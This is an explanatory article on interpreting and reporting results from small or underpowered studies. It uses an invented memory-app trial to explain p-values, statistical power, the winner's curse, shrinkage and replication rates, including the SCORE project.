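# How language models should report findings from small or underpowered studies

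## What makes a study small or underpowered?

A study is underpowered when it has a low chance of detecting an effect of a plausible size for its question. Jacob Cohen drew attention to this problem in psychology in 1962. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) still described underpowered studies as widespread in the field.

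Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a memory-training app works, and the best available evidence is one study of 40 people that found a statistically significant improvement. A plain "yes" would claim too much, but the study is still some evidence that the app works. Judging how much weight to give the study requires a few statistical ideas, which are easiest to follow with numbers.

### An invented study of 40 students

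Suppose researchers randomly assign 40 students to two groups of 20. One group trains with the app for four weeks while the other carries on as usual, and then everyone takes the same memory test. The app group averages 57 points and the comparison group 50. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, is 10 points in each group.

The 40 students are the sample. The user is asking about a much larger population, everyone who might use the app, so the researchers have to estimate the answer from the students they tested. They estimate that the effect size, or the size of the difference, is 7 points. Because memory tests use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation to get Cohen's d, which here is 7/10 = 0.70.

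A different 40 students would have produced a different estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one such sample to the next. For two groups of n people each, the standard error of d is roughly √(2/n), so with 20 students per group it is √(2/20) = 0.316. Because of the square root, halving it takes four times as many people.

The 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.08 to 1.32, or from less than one point to 13 points on the memory test. Statisticians construct confidence intervals so that, over many studies, a stated share of them, usually 95%, would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this does not give this particular interval a 95% chance of containing the true effect. That claim would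 need further assumptions about how large such effects tend to be. Effect sizes inside the interval do fit the data better than those outside it, provided the assumptions behind the analysis hold. The results from these forty students are therefore compatible with both a trivial benefit and an enormous one.

Estimates from real studies of this size vary just as widely. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) shows a collection of studies that compared the vocabulary of old and young adults. Together, they indicate that old adults know more words. But among studies with about 20 participants, the estimates ranged from d = –1.5, a strong advantage for the young, to d = 2.5, an even stronger one for the old. Someone who read only one of those small studies could have concluded that either group had a strong advantage, or that neither did.

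### What the p-value does not tell

The study's p-value is 0.027. If the app made no difference at all, and every other assumption of the analysis were correct, a gap between the groups at least this large in either direction would turn up about 2.7% of the time. By convention researchers call a result statistically significant when p is at or below 0.05. (These figures use the normal approximation. The t-test that is usual for groups this small would give a slightly larger p-value and a slightly wider interval.)

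The p-value of 0.027 rests on the assumption that the app does nothing, so it can't be the probability that the app is useless or that the result was a fluke. It also rests on the assumption that nobody picked the result for its p-value. If the researchers gave five memory tests and wrote up the one that came out best, 0.027 no longer has its usual meaning.

The p-value does not measure the size of the effect either. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, points out that even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. With 3,920 people in each group, a d of 0.05, or half a point on the memory test, would give the same p = 0.027 as the invented study. If an assistant reports only "a significant improvement", its user can't tell these two results apart.

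1 minus p is also not the chance that a second study would reach significance. If the true effect is 0.70, another study of the same size has about a 60% chance of doing so. If the true effect is smaller, the chance is lower, and we can't tell from the first study's p-value whether it is smaller.

Trained researchers often make these mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how students, clinicians and scientists interpret such results. An influential 1986 quiz describes an experiment much like the invented one, with 20 people per group and p = 0.01, and gives six false statements about it. Of the 70 academic psychologists who took the quiz, between 60% and 86% accepted each of three statements as true. When another team later used the same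 questions, 80% of research methods instructors got at least one wrong. In a different study, students saw only whether a result was significant and had to guess the effect size. They associated "significant" with large effects.

### Power depends on more than the number of people

Statistical power is the probability that a study gives a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. In the invented study, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which means an observed d of at least 0.62 in either direction. Suppose the app does help, with a true d of 0.3. Estimates from repeated studies would scatter around 0.3 with a standard error of 0.316, so an estimate would have to be about one standard error above the true effect to be significant. That would happen about 16% of the time, and every such estimate would be at least double the true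 effect.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power. For a two-group comparison, that requires roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people per group, or 15.7/d². For d = 0.3 that comes to 175 per group, nearly nine times what the study had. The table gives the same two calculations for other true effects.

| True effect (d) | Power with 20 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 393 |
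| 0.3 | 16% | 175 |
| 0.4 | 24% | 99 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 63 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 33 |
| 1.0 | 89% | 16 |

A study is small if it has few participants, and underpowered if it has too few to reliably detect the effect in question. Forty students are plenty if the true effect is one standard deviation. But a trial with 5,000 people in each of two groups would be underpowered for an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, with only about 32% power to detect it.

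Choosing which row of the table applies takes judgement and is the hardest part of the exercise. Altoè and colleagues advise basing the plausible effect on a thorough reading of the earlier literature, on meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) or on expert knowledge. The study's own estimate is not a suitable basis. Putting the observed 0.70 back into the formula gives 60% power, but Greenland and colleagues note that power calculated this way is only the p-value in another form. For psychology in general, Brysbaert suggests d = 0.4 as a first guess at the smallest effect worth looking for, while Altoè and colleagues treat 0.35 as a reasonable average when nothing else is known. With either value, the invented study has power of 24% or less, so its weakness doesn't depend on the choice of 0.3.

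Power this low is also common in real studies. *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value* (Mezones-Holguín, Al-kassab-Córdova and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that nine out of ten clinical trials have less than 80% power, with a median of 13%. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates between 8% and 30% for neuroscience.

Low power also makes negative results hard to interpret. If the 40 students had shown a d of 0.3, the p-value would have been 0.34 and the interval would have run from –0.32 to 0.92. Summarizing this as "the app does not work" would be as wrong as overstating the positive result, because the data would still be compatible with a large benefit. Even good studies can seem to contradict each other if readers look only at significance. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies each have 80%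 power to detect a real effect, there is a 32% chance that one will be significant and the other won't.

### When a few people are enough

The d in the formula above depends on the standard deviation of the scores, which researchers can reduce. Part of the spread in scores comes from lasting differences between people, and part comes from noise in measuring each person. Averaging many measurements per person reduces the noise. Baker and colleagues write the standard deviation of the sample as √(σ_b² + σ_w²/k), where σ_b is the spread between people, σ_w is the spread within one person's measurements, and k is the number of measurements per person.

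They applied this to an experiment on attention in which people responded on average 51 milliseconds more slowly when a cue had pointed them to the wrong place. The standard deviation was 41 milliseconds between people and 151 milliseconds between trials within one person. Their formula gives a d of about 0.33 with one trial per person, 0.96 with twenty and 1.2 with two hundred. Eight participants were enough for 80% power if each did more than 50 trials. About six were enough in a study of visual contrast detection, where the effect was very large (d = 1.8) and each person did hundreds of trials.

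Some fields routinely measure a few people many times. Smith and Little (2018) defend this design in *Small is beautiful*, and note that Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out the law of forgetting with himself as the only subject. Each participant in such a design is close to a complete experiment, so an effect that appears in all five participants has in a sense already been repeated four times. Smith and Little also argue that if small samples alone made findings unreliable, vision science should be in serious trouble, because its papers often report two or three observers. They see no sign that it is. A recent example is *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks*, whose experiments had five or six participants who completed 5,940 trials each.

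This defence has limits, some of which Smith and Little state themselves. They concede that the famous small studies are the ones that survived, and that many others from the same period produced no lasting knowledge. Vision science also benefits from precise measurement, strong theories and observers who differ little from one another. Memory training has none of these advantages. Students may differ a lot in how much they gain from an app, and no student can repeat the training a thousand times from a fresh start.

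More testing would still help the app study a little. Suppose the true benefit is 3 points and half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in scores is noise between test sessions. If each student took five tests after the training instead of one, the standard deviation would fall from 10 to 7.7, and the number of students needed for 80% power would drop from 175 to 105 per group. With unlimited testing it would still be 88, because the differences between students remain.

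The number of participants a study needs also depends on how it compares conditions. When each person can do both conditions, lasting differences between people largely cancel out, so the study needs fewer participants. For a d of 0.4, Brysbaert calculates that this design needs 52 participants in total, while a comparison of two separate groups needs 99 in each.

### Imprecision and bias

So far this section has covered imprecision, the random error that comes from having too little data. A study can also be wrong because of a flaw in how the researchers designed or ran it, and adding participants does not fix that. In *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for writing medical reviews, Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017) separate the two by imagining many repeats of the same study. Imprecision would make the results vary but still average out to the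 right answer, while bias would make them wrong on average.

The invented study has an obvious possible source of bias. The comparison students know they got no training, while the app users expect to have improved and may try harder on the test. Suppose the extra effort raises scores by d = 0.2 and the app itself does nothing. A study with 2,000 students in each group would then find an effect of about 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.26 and a tiny p-value. Mezones-Holguín and colleagues stress that the p-value accounts only for random error, so a reader could not detect the bias from these figures.

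*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States in 2021. A survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, while a survey of about 1,000 people tracked the true figure well. A random sample of 250,000 would have had a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the Facebook survey's error was more than eighty times what its size would suggest. Its respondents were not representative of American adults, and more answers from the same kinds of people only made the wrong figure look more certain.

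A replication tests an earlier claim with new data, for example by giving the app to a new group of students. It can show whether the first result was a fluke, but if it copies a flawed design, it may also copy the bias. A reproduction reanalyses the original data, which can catch calculation mistakes but still relies on the same 40 students.

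## How wrong can a significant result from a small study be?

The 40 students in the invented study gave an estimate of d = 0.70. Suppose again that the app's true effect is 0.3, and that 1,000 teams each repeat the study with new students. Their estimates would average about 0.3, but only about 158 teams would get a significant result, which requires an estimate beyond 0.62 in either direction. About 156 of them would report a benefit at least double the true effect, and the other two would conclude that the app does harm. The 158 significant estimates would have an average size of 0.78, which is 2.6 times the true effect.

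This is the winner's curse, the tendency of estimates selected for significance to exceed the true effect. It happens even if none of the teams makes a mistake. Averaging all 1,000 results would give the right answer, but someone who saw only the significant ones couldn't do that. Journals do some of this selecting when they prefer significant results, and van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, point out that readers do it too when they focus on significant findings. They also plotted more than a million results from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019 and found strikingly few estimates within two standard errors of zero.

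Confidence intervals are also less reliable when only significant results are selected. Van Zwet and Cator proved that when power is 50% or less, the intervals around significant estimates contain the true value less often than they should. In the example, 95% of all 1,000 intervals would contain the true effect of 0.3, but only 83% of the 158 significant ones would. If the true effect were 0.1, 41% of the significant ones would contain it.

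A stricter significance threshold makes the exaggeration worse. If the teams needed p < 0.005, an estimate would have to reach 0.89, three times the true effect, to be significant.

### Errors of size and direction

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) recommends two measures of how misleading a significant result could be. The Type M (magnitude) error, or exaggeration ratio, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The Type S (sign) error is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign.

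Both errors depend only on z, the true effect measured in standard errors. With 20 people per group and a true d of 0.3, the standard error is 0.316, so z is 0.3/0.316 = 0.95. The Type S error is Φ(–1.96 – z) divided by the power, where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x. Here that is 0.0018/0.158, or about 1%. The table gives both errors for studies of this size.

| True effect (d) | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio (Type M) | Wrong direction (Type S) |
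|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 2.6 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.7 | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.3 | under 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 1.07 | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

The second column barely changes over the first four rows. A significant estimate from a study this small will be around 0.8 whether the true effect is 0.1 or 0.5, so its size depends more on the number of students than on how well the app works.

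Gelman and Carlin calculate that a study with 80% power has an exaggeration ratio of only 1.12 and almost no risk of a wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it falls below about 10%.

One of their examples shows that this can happen in a study of thousands. Kanazawa (2007) used a survey of 2,972 people to argue that attractive parents have more daughters. The most attractive parents had girls as their first child 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). But decades of research on births have rarely found differences of more than about 1 percentage point. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would on average be 8 times too large and have a 19% chance of pointing the wrong way. If it were 0.3 points, the result would on average be 25 times too large and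 have about a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.

Some methodologists doubt that these two measures are the right tools. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens, Altoè and others argue that a researcher who thinks an effect of exactly zero is implausible should test against the smallest effect that matters. They prefer to warn people about exaggeration with the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Lakens (2025) calls the idea of a Type S error incoherent. Gelman replied there that he still recommends both measures widely, but rarely needs them himself because he seldom selects results by significance.

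Both sides agree that selection inflates estimates. The critical effect size is easier to use when reading a single paper, because it requires no guess about the true effect. It is 1.96 standard errors, or 0.62 for the invented study. If effects of that size are rare in the field, a significant estimate is probably too large.

### Why passing a weak test isn't impressive

A small, noisy study may reach significance because of the noise, so a significant result doesn't show that the effect is strong. Altoè and colleagues discuss the belief that it does as the fallacy that "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger", a phrase from Loken and Gelman. Replication Index's *Confused about Effect Sizes?* (2018) quotes Loken and Gelman's analogy of hearing that a friend ran a mile in five minutes with a heavy backpack. We would rightly assume that she could run even faster without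 it, because a backpack can only slow a runner down, but noise can push an estimate in either direction.

A significant result is evidence for an effect to the extent that it is more likely when the effect is real than when it isn't. With 20 students per group, a true effect of 0.3 produces a significant result 16% of the time, and an app that does nothing produces one 5% of the time, so a significant result is about three times as likely if the app works. With 175 students per group, the figures are 80% and 5%. A significant result is then 16 times as likely if the app works, which makes it much stronger evidence than one from the smaller study.

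Low power raises the share of significant results that are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 apps, half of which have an effect of 0.3 while the rest do nothing. With 20 students per group, they would get about 79 true positives and 25 false ones, so 24% of their significant results would be false. With 175 per group, the share would be 6%. If only one app in ten worked, the share would be 74% with 20 students per group and 36% with 175. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, gets similar figures from simulated experiments. He also finds that 26% of results with a p-value just under 0.05 are false, even with good power and half of the tested effects real.

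These percentages depend on a guess about how many apps do nothing at all. Exaggeration does not require any of them to be useless.

### Small samples from a large data set

Researchers can observe the winner's curse in real data by drawing many small samples from a large one. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* (Ebadi, Kaderi and colleagues, 2026) did this with recordings of electrical brain activity from 2,874 children and teenagers. Some had ADHD, autism, anxiety or a learning disorder, and 558 had no diagnosis. The researchers compared a random group of patients with a random group without a diagnosis on 103 features of the recordings, drawing new groups 1,000 times at each sample size.

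Studies in this field typically have about 30 people per group. At that size, average statistical power was about 10% for the differences that were reliably significant in the full data. One such difference was in alpha power, a measure of brain rhythms. In the full data, alpha power was higher in children without a diagnosis than in autistic children, but in samples of 30 it could appear higher, lower or no different.

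The small samples also exaggerated the differences. At 30 per group, 98.6% of the significant features had effect sizes more than five times as large as in the full data. Effect size here is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a measurement that group membership accounts for. This share grows roughly with the square of d, so a fivefold exaggeration is a factor of about 2.2 in d. With 60 people in total, a difference needs a partial eta squared of about 0.067 to be significant. No difference in the full data exceeded 0.06, so any significant result from a sample this small had to be an overestimate.

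Ebadi and colleagues also report that differences in autism and ADHD were significant in 95% of the draws once there were about 480 people per group. This figure is less informative, because samples that large contain most of the available children and so overlap heavily. Small samples made true detections rare but did not make false positives more frequent. With 30 people per group, the false positive rate for autism was 4.9%, almost exactly the nominal 5%.

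### Discounting the estimate

If significant estimates from small studies are usually too large, a reader should revise them downward, which statisticians call shrinkage. How far to revise them depends on how large effects in the field tend to be, as described by a prior distribution chosen before seeing the new result.

Suppose the true effects of memory-training programmes have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. Only about one programme in a hundred would then have a benefit of 0.70 or more. For a normal prior like this one, van Zwet and Cator give the best estimate as

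observed d × τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and SE is the standard error. For the invented study this is 0.70 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) = 0.33, less than half of the observed effect. The standard deviation around the new estimate is √(0.09 × 0.10 / 0.19) = 0.22, which gives a 95% range of about –0.10 to 0.76. If the prior is right, this range has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, which isn't true of an ordinary confidence interval. The probability that the app helps at all would be about 94%, so the study still favours it.

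A result from a larger study needs a smaller correction. If 200 students per group had shown the same d of 0.70, the best estimate would be 0.63.

The prior can come from earlier results. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, built one from 23,747 medical trials in the Cochrane database of reviews. Observed results vary because of both random error and differences in true effects, so they used each trial's standard error to subtract the random error and estimate how the true effects vary. They found that a trial with the median power of 13% would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 2.9 if it reached significance. But trials with more power reach significance more often, so the typical exaggeration among results with p = 0.05 was about 1.7. Applying their prior to the invented study lowers the estimate from 0.70 to about 0.46.

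The main objection is that the answer depends on the prior, as the gap between 0.33 and 0.46 shows. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.3 would give an estimate of 0.13, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 would give 0.50. Colquhoun warns that choosing a prior can come close to feeding one's prejudices into the result. A prior based on thousands of trials is less open to this problem, but van Zwet and colleagues expect many statisticians to deny that a new trial is comparable to such a broad collection. They do not suggest that their method should replace others. Published effects are also a risky basis for a prior, because the winner's curse has already inflated many of them.

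Still, refusing to use a prior doesn't avoid the problem, because taking 0.70 as the best estimate amounts to treating every effect size as equally likely beforehand, including absurdly large ones. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (Gelman, 2023) says in its subtitle that it is now "kind of irresponsible" to ignore the thousands of earlier medical trials. For a memory app, 0.33 and 0.46 are both rough figures, but either is easier to defend than 0.70.

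### Would the result be significant again?

We can use the same reasoning to estimate the chance that a second study of the same size would also find a significant result. Vu and Faridani (2026) did this for several fields in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* and checked their estimates against real replications.

In their model, each study in a field has a true effect z, again measured in standard errors. The study's estimate is z plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. A journal then publishes the study with a probability that can depend on how large the estimate is, but not on its sign. A replication succeeds if a new study with the same sample size gives a significant result in the same direction as the original. The probability of success for a published result with a given p-value is

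r(p) = ∫ [1 – Φ(1.96 – z)] φ(c – z) π(z) dz / ∫ φ(c – z) π(z) dz.

Here π(z) describes how common each true effect is in the field, counting positive and negative effects alike. The number c is the original estimate's distance from zero in standard errors, such as 1.96 for p = 0.05. φ is the height of the normal curve, so φ(c – z) measures how well a true effect of z fits the original result. The part in square brackets is the chance that the second study succeeds if the true effect is z. The formula averages that chance over all possible true effects, giving more weight to those that are common and fit the original result.

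With the prior from the shrinkage example, the formula gives a 23% chance that a repeat of the invented study would reach significance. The chance would be 60% if the true effect were equal to the observed 0.70.

Vu and Faridani estimated π(z) for three sets of studies that other teams later tried to replicate: 18 laboratory experiments in economics, 73 psychology findings, and 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. The table shows the probability of a successful replication at the original sample size.

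| Original p-value | Economics | Psychology | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

An original p-value of 0.05 rather than 0.10 raises the chance of success by only 3 to 6 percentage points. For an 80% chance, the original p-value would have to be about 0.0001 or lower. The chance of success is higher in fields with larger samples. In a separate set of 21,740 results from leading economics journals, the chance at p = 0.05 was 34% for randomized trials and between 43% and 50% for observational studies.

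Publication bias does not lower these probabilities. If journals published every study with p = 0.05 but only a tenth of those with p = 0.30, readers would see far too few results with p = 0.30. But the journals would treat all studies with p = 0.05 alike, so the mix of large and small true effects behind those studies would stay the same. In the formula, the journals' selection function appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. The researchers still had to correct for publication bias when they estimated π(z), because published results alone would make large effects look too common.

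*Confused about Effect Sizes?* blames the replication crisis mainly on undisclosed selection for significance. This is partly compatible with Vu and Faridani's position, because selection determines how many of the results we read are significant, while Vu and Faridani ask what to expect from a result once we know its p-value. They also argue that nudging a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 hardly matters, because results with either value have nearly the same chance of replicating. That argument doesn't cover a researcher who tries many analyses and reports the best one, which can move a p-value much further.

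To check the model, the researchers adjusted its predictions to the sample sizes of the replications, which were usually larger than those of the original studies, and compared them with prediction markets in which academics had bet on the outcomes. For the 70 studies with both kinds of forecast, the model's probabilities closely matched how often findings replicated, while the markets' probabilities were too high. The average squared error was 0.216 for the model and 0.220 for the markets.

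The model's performance is impressive because it uses only test statistics and still predicted about as well as experts who know the studies. But the difference is tiny, and the markets did better in social science. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so neither method is good at predicting which individual findings will replicate. Seventy studies are also too few to rule out moderate errors in the model's probabilities.

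A same-sized study will often miss a real effect, so a 25% chance of replicating does not mean that 75% of such findings are false. To separate false findings from real effects that fail to replicate, Vu and Faridani call an effect "near null" if it is smaller than 0.315 standard errors, which would be a d of about 0.1 in the invented study. In economics, they estimate that only 16% of findings with p = 0.05 are near null. Most of the rest are real effects that the original studies exaggerated. For the social science experiments, the estimate is 76%. It comes from only 21 papers, but it means that the reassuring result from economics does not carry over to every field.

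### What a nonsignificant result can show

If the app has a true effect of 0.3, a study with 20 students per group will miss it 84% of the time. If the app does nothing, the study will find no significant effect 95% of the time. These numbers are so close that a nonsignificant result hardly helps tell the two cases apart. Someone who initially thought the two cases were equally likely should raise the probability that the app does nothing from 50% to just 53%. With 175 students per group, the same result would raise it to 83%.

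To show that an effect is absent or too small to matter, a study needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude every effect that would matter. If a benefit below 0.2 standard deviations isn't worth having, a study that finds no difference at all needs about 193 people per group for its 95% interval to stay within 0.2 of zero, and few small studies come close to that number. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) concludes from 23,551 medical trials that nonsignificant results often correspond to important effects.

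Failed replications call for the same caution. Vu and Faridani calculate that for an economics finding with p = 0.05, a failed replication of the same size raises the probability of a near-null effect only from 16% to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%. They recommend that replicators use the largest sample they can.

Researchers often make a replication study too small because they trust the first estimate. Planning for a d of 0.70 with 80% power calls for 33 students per group. If the true effect is 0.3, that study has only 23% power and will probably find no significant effect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine. An early trial suggests that a drug cuts the rate of a bad outcome by 35%, so researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough for the next trial. The true reduction is 8%, the larger trial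 finds nothing significant, and people conclude that the first result did not replicate. The drug does work, but the early trial overestimated its effect.

Some researchers judge whether a completed study was too small by calculating its power from the observed effect. As Greenland and colleagues point out, this post hoc power is only the p-value in another form. A result with p = 0.05 always has a post hoc power of 50%, whatever the field or sample size, and a p of 0.34 converts to 16%. Every nonsignificant result therefore has a post hoc power below 50%, so reporting that the power was low adds no information. For significant results, the calculation overstates the power because it treats an inflated estimate as the true effect.

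Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating power and the two errors after a study, provided the assumed effect comes from outside the study. They consider this most useful when the result is significant, which is when researchers are least likely to ask whether the study was large enough.

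## How often do published findings replicate, and how can one finding be checked?

Vu and Faridani used p-values to estimate how often findings would replicate. Other researchers have measured the replication rate directly by repeating a set of published studies with new data and counting how many results appear again.

The best-known early attempt to measure how often findings replicate is the Open Science Collaboration's Reproducibility Project: Psychology (2015), which repeated 100 studies from leading psychology journals. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 97 studies with a significant original result, only 36% gave a significant result in the same direction again. Later teams repeated laboratory experiments in economics and social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Across all these projects, about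 half of the findings replicated, and the new effects were about half as large as the original ones. In cancer biology, the New York Times (2026) describes a project that repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, fewer than half of which replicated.

The 36% figure is probably too low an estimate of how often psychology findings replicate. Holzmeister and colleagues point out that the psychology team did not fully allow for inflated original estimates when it chose its sample sizes, so its replications were also underpowered.

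### The SCORE project

The US defence research agency DARPA funded the largest project so far, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the project, in which 865 researchers started from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education.

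*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replications. Teams started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original researchers had not. Each team registered its plan in advance, after outside reviewers had checked it.

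Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated with a significant result and the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and when each paper counts only once, the rate is 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). By the same count, the replications found no significant effect for 40.4% of papers and a significant effect with a different pattern for 9.7%.

Effect sizes fell even more sharply. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. For a comparison of two groups of equal size, this means Cohen's d fell from about 0.52 to 0.20.

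The winner's curse can account for part of this drop. The median original study had 206 participants, and at that size a correlation must be at least about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, such a study can reach significance only by overestimating it. Tyner and colleagues selected only positive results for replication, so they expected some decline.

The replications had a reported median power of 99.6%, but this figure assumes that the original effect sizes were right. The median replication had 545 participants, which gives only about 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.10. Some of the failed replications therefore probably missed effects that are real but small.

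Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. With only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers, differences this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). Psychology, the field most associated with the replication crisis, had a rate of 49.0%, so these results give no reason to distrust it more than the other fields.

The 49.3% doesn't necessarily apply to other research. The sample contains only quantitative papers with positive results, mostly from prominent journals, and none published after 2018. Teams could also attempt only the replications they had the time, money and expertise to do.

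### Why one set of replications gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%

Suppose another team repeats the memory-app study with 200 students per group and finds d = 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. The original estimate was 0.70, with an interval from 0.08 to 1.32. Whether the finding replicated depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions to their own results. The table lists six of them and shows whether the app finding would count as replicated under each.

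| A replication succeeds if ... | SCORE papers that succeeded | The app study |
|---|---|---|
| the old and new data together give a significant effect in the original direction (meta-analysis) | 74.8% | success |
| the new data do not rule out an effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting (small telescopes) | 69% | failure |
| the new estimate lies in the range expected from the imprecision of both studies (prediction interval) | 51% | success |
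| the new result is significant, with the original pattern | 49.3% | success |
| the new estimate lies inside the original confidence interval | 39% | success |
| the original estimate lies inside the new confidence interval | 28.6% | failure |

The meta-analysis criterion gives the highest rate because it includes the original result in the evidence, and every original result was positive. If the original estimate is inflated, the combined estimate is too. The criterion in the last row is the strictest of the six because it treats the original estimate as exact. A large replication has a narrow interval, which will usually exclude an inflated original estimate even when the effect is real. This criterion would also fail a replication that found a much larger effect than the original.

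The "small telescopes" criterion is a test of whether the original study was large enough to detect the effect. With 20 students per group, the app study had a 33% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.48. The new data rule out an effect that large, so the replication counts as a failure even though it found a significant benefit.

The criteria often disagree about individual papers too, with a median correlation of 0.51 between the verdicts of any two. When the replication teams gave their own opinion on whether a finding had replicated, they almost always followed statistical significance.

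Tyner and colleagues do not name a best criterion. Holzmeister and colleagues think two measures are enough for most purposes: whether the new result is significant in the original direction, and how large the new effect is relative to the original. The app's benefit appeared again at about 36% of its original size. That is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy the app than a verdict of success or failure.

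### How much one replication should change our minds

A replication can fail even when the original claim is true. The new study may miss a real effect by chance, the researchers may make a mistake in carrying out the plan, or the study may differ from the original in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

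Holzmeister and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the 2015 psychology project, a successful replication raised the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 98%, while a failed one lowered it to 6%. These figures follow from Bayes' rule if the replications had about 95% power. If the original studies overestimated their effects, however, the replications could have had less power. With only 50% power, a failure would lower the probability to about 40%, while a success would still raise it to 96%. A failed replication is therefore strong evidence against a hypothesis only if the replication had enough power to detect an effect of realistic size.

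This also explains why Vu and Faridani, who assumed a replication no larger than the original, found that a failed replication should barely change our confidence in an economics finding. Holzmeister and colleagues recommend planning replications with 90% power to detect between half and two-thirds of the original effect. If the original p-value was close to 0.05, that takes roughly six to ten times the original sample. For the app study, detecting half of the original effect would take about 172 students per group.

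A successful replication has limits as well, because it may repeat a bias in the original design.

### Does "crisis" overstate it?

Some researchers think the alarming headlines go too far. In *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders argues that many of the half of studies that missed significance still found a smaller effect in the same direction. He also notes that the papers date from 2009 to 2018, before many journals began to require authors to share data and code. In economics and political science papers from 2022 and 2023, another team could reproduce 85% of results from the original data and code, compared with about 54% in SCORE.

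The improvement in reproduction is encouraging, but Saunders says nobody knows yet whether replication has improved as well. He finds the fall in effect sizes more alarming than the headline rate.

Tyner and colleagues argue that the best replication rate is unknown and probably depends on what the research is for. Researchers exploring unlikely ideas should expect many false leads, while a government choosing a policy needs findings that replicate. They see overconfidence as the problem to solve, rather than unreplicability in itself.

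If a user asks about one paper from these journals, the dispute makes little difference to the answer. Before further checks, a large new study would have about an even chance of reaching significance, and would probably find a much smaller effect than the published one.

### Looking up a single finding

An assistant can give a better estimate than this average if someone has already repeated the study. *Did you know this study was replicated?*, by Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, describes how Röseler watched a television programme about Elizabeth Loftus's false-memory research and wondered whether it had held up. He typed "Loftus" into the Replication Atlas, a lookup tool, and found two successful replications, from 1978 and 1995.

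The Atlas draws on FLoRA, the Library of Reproduction and Replication Attempts. FORRT, a community of researchers that promotes open science, maintains FLoRA, which succeeded the FORRT Replication Database. FLoRA holds more than 2,100 pairs of original and repeat studies, and another 1,000 await validation. Software that uses a language model searches for new entries, and two people check each one. An assistant can look up a paper in the database by its DOI, the permanent identifier its publisher assigned.

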